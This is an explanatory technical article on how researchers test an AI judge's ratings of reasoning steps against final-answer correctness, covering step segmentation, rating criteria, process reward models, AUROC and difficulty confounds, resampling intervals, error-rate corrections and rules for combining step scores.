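# Checking an AI judge's ratings of reasoning steps against final answers

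## What is a step rating, and why compare it with the final answer?

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a hard question. This written reasoning is called a trace, and each segment of it, such as a numbered line or a paragraph, is a step. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate another model's output, and a step rating is the number or verdict it gives to a single step. Developers use step ratings to choose among several solutions, to reward good reasoning during training, and to find where a solution went wrong. These uses depend on the ratings being right, and one common check is whether they are higher in traces that end in the correct answer.

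Suppose a model has to solve this problem: Maya buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 18 and shares the rest equally among 3 cups. How many pencils are in each cup? The reference answer is 14. The model writes the four steps below, and a judge rates each from 0 (surely wrong) to 1 (surely right).

| Step | Text | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five boxes of 12 hold 60 pencils. | 0.98 |
| 2 | Giving away 18 leaves 60 − 18 = 48. | 0.06 |
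| 3 | Sharing among 3 cups gives 48 ÷ 3 = 16. | 0.55 |
| 4 | Each cup holds 16 pencils. | 0.30 |

The outcome label records whether the final answer matches a trusted reference answer or passes an automatic check. Here the label is "wrong", because 16 is not 14, and the low rating at step 2 agrees with it. To test a judge, researchers use a combining rule to turn each trace's ratings into one score, then look for the same agreement across hundreds or thousands of traces.

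Step 3 is hard to rate because its division is correct, but the 48 it uses comes from an earlier mistake. In *Hard2Verify*, a set of expert-marked solutions to olympiad problems, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) count any step derived from an earlier mistake as incorrect. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark only the earliest error because they regard the correctness of later steps as ambiguous. A judge's rating of 0.55 for step 3 may reflect uncertainty about the arithmetic or a different convention from the one its testers intended.

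### Cutting a trace into steps

The steps in the pencil trace were already numbered. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) prompted for numbered traces for physics problems, with one logical operation per step. When steps aren't numbered, researchers need another rule for dividing the trace, and they usually split it at blank lines. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses this rule but acknowledges that there is limited empirical validation of methods for splitting traces.

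Splitting a solution at blank lines can produce very uneven steps. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions used blank lines so often that the steps were logically incomplete, while others packed several inferences into one long paragraph. They removed the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) distrust that method for long traces, because a model may split the same text differently on each run or rewrite it unnoticed. They split at a blank line only if it follows the end of a sentence, which helps to keep code and multi-line algebra in one piece.

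Other researchers divide the reasoning by sentence or by purpose. *StepWiser* (2025) gives each chunk a single objective, such as setting up an equation. *AbductionBench* (2026) uses the model's own step numbering if there is any, and otherwise counts each inference as one step. *TRACES* (2026) reviews the options and notes that there is no consensus on what a step is.

How the trace is split into steps changes what the judge rates. If steps 2 and 3 of the pencil trace become one segment, a wrong subtraction and a correct division share one rating. If step 2 becomes two segments, "Maya gives away 18" and "60 − 18 = 48", the share of steps with a fresh error drops from one in four to one in five, though the reasoning is the same. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), process reward models sometimes penalise valid partial steps only because the text was split at an awkward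 point.

Splitting a trace into more steps also gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of sound steps, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one step in about 8% of sound four-step traces and about 96% of sound 154-step traces. Wang and colleagues studied one set of competition-mathematics traces that averaged 154 steps.

Some findings hold even when reasoning traces are split into different units. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) compared splitting 100 traces by paragraph and by sentence. Using sentences raised the average number of units per trace from 111.7 to 182.3, but the annotated mix of mental processes stayed broadly the same. The study classified the kind of thinking in each unit, though, and correctness ratings may be more sensitive to how a trace is split.

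### What a rating can be about

The instruction "Rate this step" is incomplete, since a step can be good or bad in several respects. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys the criteria in use and sorts them into four groups.

| Quality | A step has it when | A pencil step that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness (factual accuracy) | it is true to the question and any documents supplied with it | "Maya buys 5 boxes of 10" |
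| Validity | it contains no error of logic or calculation | "60 − 18 = 48" |
| Coherence | earlier steps supply what it relies on | "42 ÷ 3 = 14", when no earlier step produced 42 |
| Utility (usefulness) | it helps to reach the correct answer | "60 pencils are five dozen" |

These come apart easily. The incoherent step in the table is still valid, because 42 does follow from the problem. A trace that misreads 18 as 15 and concludes that each cup holds 15 pencils makes impeccable inferences from an ungrounded number. The remark about five dozen is true and useless, which is redundancy. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, define redundancy in just this way, as a valid step that lacks utility. Their evaluator, ReasonEval, assigns each step three probabilities: positive (correct and helpful), neutral (correct but no progress) and negative (incorrect).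 Then

validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral)

so a step with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 has a validity of 0.95 and a redundancy of 0.25.

The neutral class is less reliable than the formula suggests. ReasonEval learned it from PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human step labels that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In that dataset, "neutral" meant ambiguous and covered both subtly misleading steps and poor but technically valid suggestions. Redundant steps were also much harder to detect than invalid ones. The best ReasonEval model would rank a solution with an invalid step below a sound one about 91% of the time, while the best figure for redundant steps was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

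A step's utility can mean either progress along a known solution or the probability of reaching the correct answer from that point. The second definition depends on the final answer, so a good utility rating of that kind has to track outcome labels. Validity is not defined by the final answer, so a correlation between validity ratings and outcome labels would be an empirical finding.

Recent judge prompts handle these qualities differently. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) collects separate verdicts on validity and local progress. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) puts each step into one of five categories: error, redundant, mechanical, useful, or reversion (a needless retreat from a correct line of thought). The judge in *GRACE* (2026) checks only whether a step is faithful to the supplied context.

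Even the meaning of "error" varies between papers. Pandit and colleagues give no credit to a claim that lacks sufficient justification, whereas Yeadon and colleagues mark a plausible but unproved claim as an error only if it is false. An evaluator that is good at judging one quality may also be poor at judging another. In the published results that Lee and Hockenmaier compared, evaluators' scores on validity rose with their scores on coherence but were only weakly related to their scores on groundedness.

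### Prompted judges and trained reward models

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. In one experiment, Yeadon and colleagues showed their judge the problem and the solution up to the current step, then asked it for a yes-or-no verdict on that step, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. Other designs show the judge the whole trace at once. Some avoid absolute scores. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the judge compare candidate steps in pairs, because direct scores for long solutions were less consistent and agreed less well with people's judgments.

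A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to output a score for each step, usually a language model with a small scoring layer on top. What the score means depends on the training labels. If people marked steps as right or wrong, it estimates the chance that this step is correct. If the labels came from sampling continuations and counting how many succeeded, it estimates something else, which *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) writes as

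q_t = Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

After the bad subtraction in the pencil trace, the first kind of score should be near zero, but the second could be much higher if the model often notices such slips and recovers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that the two kinds also need different rules for combining step scores.

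An outcome reward model gives the complete solution a single score. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether the final answer was correct. Such a model might well give the 16-pencil trace a low score, but the score would not single out step 2. The score is also only a prediction, whereas the outcome label comes from comparing the final answer with the reference answer.

### Why test ratings against final answers?

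The direct way to test step ratings is to have experts label the steps, but this is slow. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours of human work to label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, or about 16 minutes a step. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, assigned three to each solution, and added up to two more when they disagreed. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the annotators didn't agree. The annotators also hesitated so much over problems they couldn't solve that the researchers gave them the reference solutions.

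Checking final answers takes almost no time compared with marking each step by hand. The traces that Wang and colleagues collected for AIME 2026, a mathematics competition with integer answers, contain 295,453 steps. At one minute a step, an expert would need nearly 5,000 hours to mark them, while a program can check the 1,920 final integers almost instantly. Using these outcome labels, Wang and colleagues found that their panel of judges flagged 0.99 defects per trace when the answer was right and 4.86 when it was wrong. Some of this gap may come from length, since Zheng and colleagues observed that incorrect solutions usually have more steps, and so more places to find fault.

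People also agree far more about final answers than about steps. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators independently marked 18 physics traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the trace contained any error, but only 43% on which step contained the first error. Outcome labels still depend on reference answers, which can be wrong. The same researchers closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of very hard questions, and found that 16 had incorrect or physically defective reference answers.

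### What the outcome label leaves out

A trace can be sound or flawed, and its answer can be right or wrong. That makes four combinations, and Yeadon and colleagues counted them in 237 traces from three frontier models:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 130 | 0 |
| Flawed reasoning | 24 | 83 |

The outcome label distinguishes the columns but not the rows, so the 130 sound traces and 24 flawed ones in the right-answer column all have the same label. For example, a trace for the pencil problem can contain 60 − 18 = 48, then 48 ÷ 3 = 14, where two mistakes cancel and the answer is correct. Comparing ratings with the final answer then penalizes a judge that rightly gives both steps a low rating, and makes a judge that misses both mistakes look accurate. How much this distorts the test depends on how common such traces are, which varies greatly with the difficulty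 of the problems.

The wrong-answer column is more informative, because a wrong answer nearly always means an error somewhere in the steps. Zheng and colleagues found that the answer was wrong and the annotators saw no faulty step in fewer than 1% of cases. More traces can have a wrong answer and only sound steps if the reference answer is mistaken, or if "sound" means only valid, in which case the trace that misread 18 as 15 is one of them. A wrong answer also doesn't show which step is faulty. The 16-pencil trace would get the same label if its error had come at step 3.

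Researchers who lack expert labels often draw up a different table, using the judge's score in place of the true soundness of the reasoning. Kim and Yang (2026) do this in *TRACE* with a score that measures how well a trace is built as an argument. One chemistry trace scored 0.86 out of 1 but reached the wrong answer from a false premise about how fast oxygen reacts. A psychiatric diagnosis scored 0.42 and was correct. Kim and Yang call the diagnosis a false negative, which is fair because the trace applied the right diagnostic criteria and lost marks mainly for hesitant wording. The pencil example with cancelling errors would also have a low score and a right answer, but it would deserve the low score. Someone has to read the steps to tell these two cases apart.

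One way to avoid this problem is to use only solutions with correct final answers. Xia and colleagues did this in their test for invalid steps, which contains 83 solutions with a reasoning error and 76 without one. Since every solution has the same outcome label, an evaluator can succeed only by finding a difference in the reasoning.

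## How is the comparison carried out?

A typical comparison has six stages:

1. Sample several solutions to each question.
2. Divide each trace into steps.
3. Have the judge rate every step.
4. Combine each trace's ratings into one score.
5. Check each final answer to get the outcome label.
6. Measure how well the scores agree with the labels.

The sampling has to produce both right and wrong solutions. If a model solves the pencil problem every time, its solutions can't show whether the judge can tell right ones from wrong ones. The number of samples varies widely. Yeadon and colleagues collected three solutions per question, one from each of three models. In *ToolComp*, a benchmark of tasks that require several software tools, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) collected 50 solutions per task from each of two models.

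The wording of the rating request also matters. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) compares three prompts on olympiad-level solutions from *ProcessBench*. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 65.4 out of 100 when the prompt asked for the first bad step, 50.6 when it asked for a single yes-or-no verdict, and 40.1 when it asked for a decision on each step. The highest-scoring prompt also produced the most invalid replies, 18.3% of the total. Dropping invalid replies may make a judge look better than it is if it gives them on the hardest traces. Yeadon and colleagues, comparing a judge's error detection under different prompts, used only the traces on which it gave a valid verdict every time.

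Outcome labels depend on the program or model that checks the answers. A strict rule might reject "fourteen" because the reference answer is "14". *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) recommends reporting how answers were extracted, the checker's version and its known failures. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics set, algebraically equivalent answers counted as correct, but answers that matched only because of excessive rounding didn't, so 0.18 would not necessarily match 0.175. Nath and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the checker because many of their answers were lists or dictionaries, which an exact match would reject for trivial differences in format.

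### What the judge sees

A judge can rate step 2 of the pencil trace after reading only the question and the first two steps, or after reading the whole trace. The whole trace includes the model's answer, 16. If the judge works out that the answer should be 14, it may mark down all four steps, and its score will match the outcome label even if it missed the bad subtraction. Hiding later steps prevents this for the early steps, but the last step still contains the answer, so a low rating there can come from checking the answer alone.

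Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* that a judge should see only the steps before the one it is rating, because knowing the ending invites hindsight bias. They compared this approach with showing the whole trace, using human step labels as the reference. On solutions to competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging whether a step was correct was 82.1% with the whole trace and 92.2% with only the preceding steps. But accuracy can overstate how well a judge performs when most steps are correct. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the same solutions rose from 84.0% to 95.9%, while its macro-F1, which gives correct and incorrect steps equal weight, fell from 0.823 to 0.806.

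Yeadon and colleagues got a slightly worse result from the step-by-step approach. Their judges' mean score for detecting flawed traces was 0.614 when later steps were hidden and 0.637 when the whole trace was visible, where 0.5 is chance. One reason may be that a single flagged step was enough to flag the whole trace, so false alarms accumulated. Under this rule, the judge DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the sound traces. The two findings are compatible because a judge can rate individual steps better and still do worse when those ratings are combined into one decision about the trace.

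Some judges also see the reference answer. The rating prompt in *SCOPE-RL* supplies the problem, the correct answer and the full trace, and asks the judge to rate both the final answer and the steps. Comparing these ratings with outcome labels is circular because the labels come from the same reference answer. A judge could achieve perfect agreement by checking the trace's final answer against the reference and giving every step a low rating if they don't match. A judge that doesn't see the reference answer, called answer-blind, has to rely on the problem and the trace. In Yeadon and colleagues' experiment, supplying a certified answer raised the mean detection score substantially, from 0.637 to 0.796.

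### Measures of agreement

Suppose a model produces ten solutions to one question, five right and five wrong. Judge A gives every solution a score of 0.5. Judge B gives the right ones 0.95 and the wrong ones 0.85. Judge C gives 0.8 to four right solutions and one wrong one, and 0.2 to the other five. The usual measures rank these judges differently:

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
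| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Correlation | undefined | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy (pass at 0.5 or above) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Calibration error | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-10 accuracy | 50% | 100% | 80% |

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

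AUROC = Pr(S_right > S_wrong) + ½ Pr(S_right = S_wrong)

For Judge C there are 25 such pairs. The right solution scores higher in 16, the two tie in 8, and the wrong one scores higher in 1. Counting each tie as half gives (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so Judge B gets 1.0 even though it gives wrong solutions 0.85. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports a real example, in which one model was markedly overconfident even though the probabilities it assigned to its answers on short diagnostic case descriptions had an AUROC of 0.811.

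Mistaken outcome labels pull AUROC towards 0.5. If 5% of the solutions labelled right are wrong, 10% of those labelled wrong are right, and these mistakes are unrelated to the judge's scores, a true AUROC of 0.90 will appear as 0.84.

**Correlation** usually means Pearson's r. With x as the score and y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²]

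Correlation also ignores a judge's general harshness or leniency. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical judge that consistently scores 0.3 points below human annotators. Its correlation with them is 0.95, but its Cohen's kappa, a measure of exact agreement beyond chance, is only 0.45. Of the 54 judges they tested, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80, and only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa.

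The correlation also depends on the proportion of right answers. Suppose right solutions score 0.2 higher on average than wrong ones, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2. For the same judge, the correlation is 0.45 if half the solutions are right and 0.29 if a tenth are.

**Balanced accuracy** requires a threshold that turns scores into verdicts. It is the average of two rates:

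balanced accuracy = ½ (share of right solutions passed + share of wrong solutions flagged)

Judge B scores 0.50 because it passes everything at a threshold of 0.5, but it would score 1.00 at a threshold of 0.9. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. Yeadon and colleagues used experts' labels of traces as sound or flawed instead of right and wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 65% of flawed traces and passed 54% of sound ones, while Grok 4.3 flagged 43% and passed 84%. Their balanced accuracies were close, at 0.595 and 0.632, but someone who wanted few false alarms would prefer Grok.

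**Calibration** measures how well scores match frequencies. Among solutions scored 0.8, for example, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error groups solutions by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its share of right answers. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) uses the Brier score for forecasts of whether a model will answer correctly. This is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A judge can be well calibrated without being able to tell right solutions from wrong ones, as Judge A shows. A combined score also needn't be the probability that the answer is right. If ten independent steps each have a 95% chance of being correct, the product, 0.60, is the chance that all ten are correct, but the answer may still be right if some of the mistakes are harmless.

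**Best-of-N accuracy** is the measure closest to practical use. Researchers sample N solutions to each task, keep the one the judge scores highest, and count how often it is right. With 30 solutions per task, Nath and colleagues found that a process reward model's choices were right 42.65% of the time, compared with 23.89% for an outcome reward model. With a fine-tuned solver, the process reward model reached 60.25%. The result depends on the solver as well as the judge, since no judge can pick a correct solution if all N are wrong. It also doesn't measure how well the judge scored the solutions it didn't choose.

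A related method adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest total. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make a good judge look bad. In its example, four of five solutions give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the only right one scores 2. The judge ranks the right solution above all the wrong ones, but the wrong answer still wins by 4 to 2.

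### When the judge recognises the question

A high AUROC can come entirely from differences between questions. Suppose nine of ten solutions to an easy question are right, and the judge scores all ten 0.9. Only one of ten solutions to a hard question is right, and the judge scores all of those 0.5. Pooling the 20 solutions gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a right and a wrong solution:

- In 81 pairs, a right solution to the easy question beats a wrong solution to the hard one.
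- In 18 pairs, both solutions answer the same question, so they tie.
- In one pair, the right solution to the hard question loses to the wrong solution to the easy one.

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each question it is 0.50, because every pair is a tie. The judge's scores separate the easy question from the hard one but provide no evidence that it can distinguish good reasoning from bad. Zhou and colleagues use an equivalent example with scores of 1 and 0.

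Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the example, 0.90 = 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988. With one solution per question, λ is zero, and pooled AUROC contains no direct evidence about whether a judge can separate solutions to the same question. Three solutions per question add very little evidence. In Yeadon and colleagues' data, at most 158 of the 13,910 possible pairs of a flawed and a sound trace (about 1%) share a question. To avoid relying on comparisons between questions, they kept each trace fixed and changed what the judge was told.

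Problem difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC, even when the predictor doesn't use the reasoning trace. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right, using only the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, and got an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe, a small classifier that predicts success from a model's internal activity. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough of both right and wrong solutions, its AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing.

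Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in token-level certainty, a measure of how strongly a model favours particular next words. In all 20 combinations of five models and four certainty measures, certainty distinguished easy from hard questions better than it distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. None of these experiments used a judge's step ratings, but those ratings could also appear to identify right answers by tracking question difficulty.

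According to Yeadon and colleagues, Algaba and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasoning summaries and traces help a model predict whether another model's answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with how capable the reading model was and whether it could see the question. If the reading model can estimate difficulty from the question, its success at predicting correctness may depend little on the trace.

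Judges may also treat good solutions differently on easy and hard questions. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as judges of complete solutions. The models recognised right answers more often on easy problems, but how often they caught wrong answers did not vary systematically with difficulty. Such a judge can give a right answer a lower score because the question was hard, even if it reads the solution carefully.

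The most direct remedy is to calculate AUROC separately for each question and average the results, as Zhou and colleagues and *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) do. Questions whose solutions are all right or all wrong are excluded, so the result describes questions of middling difficulty for that solver. The weighting can also matter, because questions supply different numbers of right-wrong pairs. A question with 128 right and 128 wrong solutions supplies 16,384 pairs, while one with 255 right and 1 wrong supplies 255. In Bulut's probe experiment, the within-question AUROC was 0.496 when weighted by the number of failures and 0.515 when weighted by pairs, so the conclusion didn't depend on the weighting.

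If there is only one solution per question, researchers can predict success from the question alone and then measure how much the trace improves the prediction. Bulut built a baseline from the problem's difficulty level, its topic, simple features of its text and the identity of the solver. The baseline's AUROC was 0.83 on held-out problems. Adding signals from the early reasoning raised this to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.054 to +0.167. Because the interval includes zero, there was no clear benefit, though a moderate one is still possible.

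Best-of-N accuracy avoids the confound because all N solutions answer the same question. In the two-question example, the judge has to choose at random among tied solutions, so it would be right 90% of the time on the easy question and 10% on the hard one, the same as the solver's success rates.

Recognising which questions are difficult can still be useful. Zhou and colleagues used early certainty to decide how many solutions to sample for each question, as part of a method that used 82.4% fewer tokens than always sampling 256 solutions. Between-question performance is therefore worth measuring, but it should be reported as a separate number.

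### Agreement across models

Another kind of correlation compares whole models. Nath and colleagues tested 16 models from six families on *ToolComp*'s 485 tasks. Each model first attempted the tasks, then acted as a judge, choosing between a flawed step and a human correction of it. Models with more correct final answers tended to choose the corrected step more often, with a correlation of 0.63 (p = 0.0084).

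This correlation has one data point per model and suggests that models that are better at solving problems are also better at judging steps. It doesn't show that any of these judges would rate a right solution above a wrong one. General ability could raise a model's results on both tasks.

The estimate is also uncertain. With 16 independent data points, a 95% interval for a correlation of 0.63 would run from about 0.20 to 0.86, but these points aren't fully independent, since six of the models come from OpenAI and three from Meta. The estimate also depends heavily on the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which solved only 12.8% of the tasks. Leaving it out lowers the correlation to about 0.50.

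### Why intervals should resample questions

Fifty solutions to the same question contain much less information than one solution to each of fifty questions. They share the same wording, difficulty and reference answer, so if the judge misunderstands the question, it may misjudge them all. Treating them as independent makes the results look too certain.

Suppose researchers sample 50 solutions to each of 20 questions, and the correlation in correctness between two solutions to the same question is 0.5. For estimating average accuracy, the effective sample size is

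1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 39

An accuracy of 50% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, whereas treating the solutions as independent would give a margin of 3 points. Adding more solutions per question would hardly reduce the error, since the effective sample size could never exceed 40.

Researchers usually calculate the confidence interval with a cluster bootstrap. Yeadon and colleagues drew 79 questions at random from their 79, with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They kept all the traces for each question they drew, recalculated the results, and repeated the process 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. To compare two judges, researchers can calculate the difference between them in each resample, which accounts for both having judged the same questions.

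Having few questions makes an AUROC estimate less precise, as results for Bulut's difficulty predictor show. On DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 91,573 problems, the interval for the predictor's AUROC ran from 0.870 to 0.876. On a second dataset, which had 16,384 solutions to just 64 science questions, it ran from 0.875 to 0.938, about ten times as wide.

An interval calculated by resampling reflects chance variation only in whatever was resampled. Nath and colleagues calculated their best-of-N intervals by repeatedly drawing 30 of the 50 solutions to each task, so the intervals reflect variation in which solutions the judge had to choose from, but not in which tasks were in the benchmark. Yeadon and colleagues resampled the questions and kept the panel of judges fixed, and they note that their intervals therefore don't indicate how a different judge would perform.

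### Correcting for a judge's error rates

Researchers sometimes use a judge's verdicts in place of expert labels, for example to estimate what share of 10,000 traces is sound when experts have time to mark only 200. The share that the judge passes is usually a biased estimate, but a small set of expert labels can help correct it.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a method from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Let θ be the true share of sound traces, q₁ the share of sound traces that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of flawed traces that it flags. The overall share that it passes is then

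p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the judge passes 90% of sound traces, flags 70% of flawed ones, and passes 60% of traces overall, the corrected share of sound traces is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 50%. With these error rates, the uncorrected figure is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above. The corrected share is also uncertain because q₀ and q₁ are estimates. With 100 expert-labelled traces of each kind, the 50% estimate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, even if the judge rates many more traces. The correction adjusts only the overall share and doesn't show which traces the judge got wrong.

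The denominator of the correction, Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. When J is small, slight errors in the inputs cause large errors in the estimate. In Yeadon and colleagues' answer-blind test, J was 0.69 for Fable 5, the best judge, and 0.05 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. An error of one percentage point in p would shift the corrected estimate by about 1.5 points for Fable 5 and 20 points for DeepSeek.

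The method also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the expert-labelled set and the larger one. The mix of sound and flawed traces may differ between the sets, but the judge's verdict should depend only on whether a trace is sound. *Variation in Verification* gives a reason to doubt this, because it links difficulty to the recognition of right answers. Error rates measured on easy questions could therefore give the wrong correction for hard ones.

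Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable to error because a judge's error rates can differ from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested two judges on two models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. Applying one set of error rates to both models can make the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one, and in one case the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them.

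Other methods are less sensitive to a poor judge. Prediction-powered inference starts with the average of the expert labels, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rates on the large and small sets. A variant, PPI++, makes this adjustment smaller when the judge is less informative, and it performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction in Fiedler's simulations. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using the expert labels to constrain the error rates and allowing them to vary with the judge's confidence. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative tested, with the largest gains when expert labels were scarce.

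## How are step ratings combined into one score?

The combining rule can change which solution ranks highest even if every step rating stays the same. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) applied two rules, the product and the geometric mean, to the same process reward model scores for 32 solutions per question. The two rules selected different solutions for 121 of 500 grade-school problems and 216 of 500 competition problems. In most of these cases (107 and 149, respectively), both selected solutions had the right answer, so checking only final answers would have missed most of the disagreement.

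### The formulas

A trace with n steps has ratings r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, each between 0 and 1. The last column shows the score each rule gives the 16-pencil trace, whose ratings were 0.98, 0.06, 0.55 and 0.30.

| Rule | Formula | Assumption | Pencil trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | r₁ | The opening step largely decides how the solution ends | 0.98 |
| Last | rₙ | The final rating already reflects everything before it | 0.30 |
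| Arithmetic mean | (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n | Good steps can make up for bad ones | 0.47 |
| Geometric mean | (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n) | Typical quality matters, but a very bad step should count heavily | 0.31 |
| Minimum | min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) | A trace is only as good as its worst step | 0.06 |
| Product | r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ | Every step has to be correct, and the ratings are probabilities that multiply | 0.01 |

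The geometric mean of n ratings is the nth root of their product, so the two rules can rank traces differently only when the traces differ in length. Zheng covers both rules with one formula, which divides the sum of the ratings' logarithms by n^α. Setting α to 0 gives the product's ranking, setting it to 1 gives the geometric mean's, and values in between partly correct for length.

Multiplying step ratings works only if they are between 0 and 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, five poor steps rated 2 have a product of 32, which is higher than the 25 for two perfect steps rated 5. Negative scores are a bigger problem because two of them have a positive product, such as −2 × −3 = 6. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores of models trained to classify steps as correct or incorrect, but takes the minimum score for models whose scores can be any real number.

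Some rules give certain steps more weight. *AdaRubric* (2026) has a judge rate each step from 1 to 5 and by default takes a weighted mean of the ratings, with weights that can grow exponentially towards the end of the trace. For safety-critical tasks, where one failed step should disqualify the whole attempt, it recommends using the lowest step rating instead.

Other rules emphasise the highest ratings. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, considered the maximum and the mean odds:

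mean odds = (1/n) × Σ rₜ/(1 − rₜ)

Converting ratings to odds lets a few very confident ratings dominate the combined score, because a rating of 0.99 has odds of 99 and a rating of 0.50 has odds of 1. The researchers who used odds trained their verifier on how often an imperfect solver's continuations succeeded. Such a solver often fails even from a sound step, so low ratings are less trustworthy than high ones. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) notes that one good step can't compensate for an error elsewhere, so using the maximum rating as the score makes little sense for ordinary correctness ratings.

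The right rule also depends on what the judge is rating. Xia and colleagues take the minimum step rating for validity but the maximum for redundancy. A high redundancy rating is bad, so in both cases the combined score is the rating of the worst step.

### "This step is correct" or "this solution will end correctly"?

A step rating of 0.8 can be a correctness rating, meaning the step has an 80% chance of being correct, or a success forecast, meaning the solution has an 80% chance of ending with the right answer. The rule for combining the ratings into one score should depend on which kind they are.

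**Correctness ratings** suit the product or the minimum. If each rating is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the chain rule of probability gives

Pr(all steps correct) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If each rating is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product of the ratings is the probability that every step is correct, even when errors aren't independent. If each rating instead ignores the other steps, the product is right only when errors are independent. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that a ten-step solution is based on a correct reading of the question, and has no other doubts. If it rates every step 0.9, the product is 0.35, because the same doubt is counted ten times. The lowest rating, 0.9, is the correct probability in this case. In general, the lowest rating is an upper limit on the probability that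 all steps are correct, since that can't exceed the probability that the weakest step is correct.

Inferring a correct answer from correct steps requires another assumption. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) states it as two axioms: the answer is right if every step is correct, and wrong if any step is incorrect. A trace with a right answer violates the second axiom if the solver made a mistake and fixed it, or if errors cancelled out. The product and minimum then give that trace a low score.

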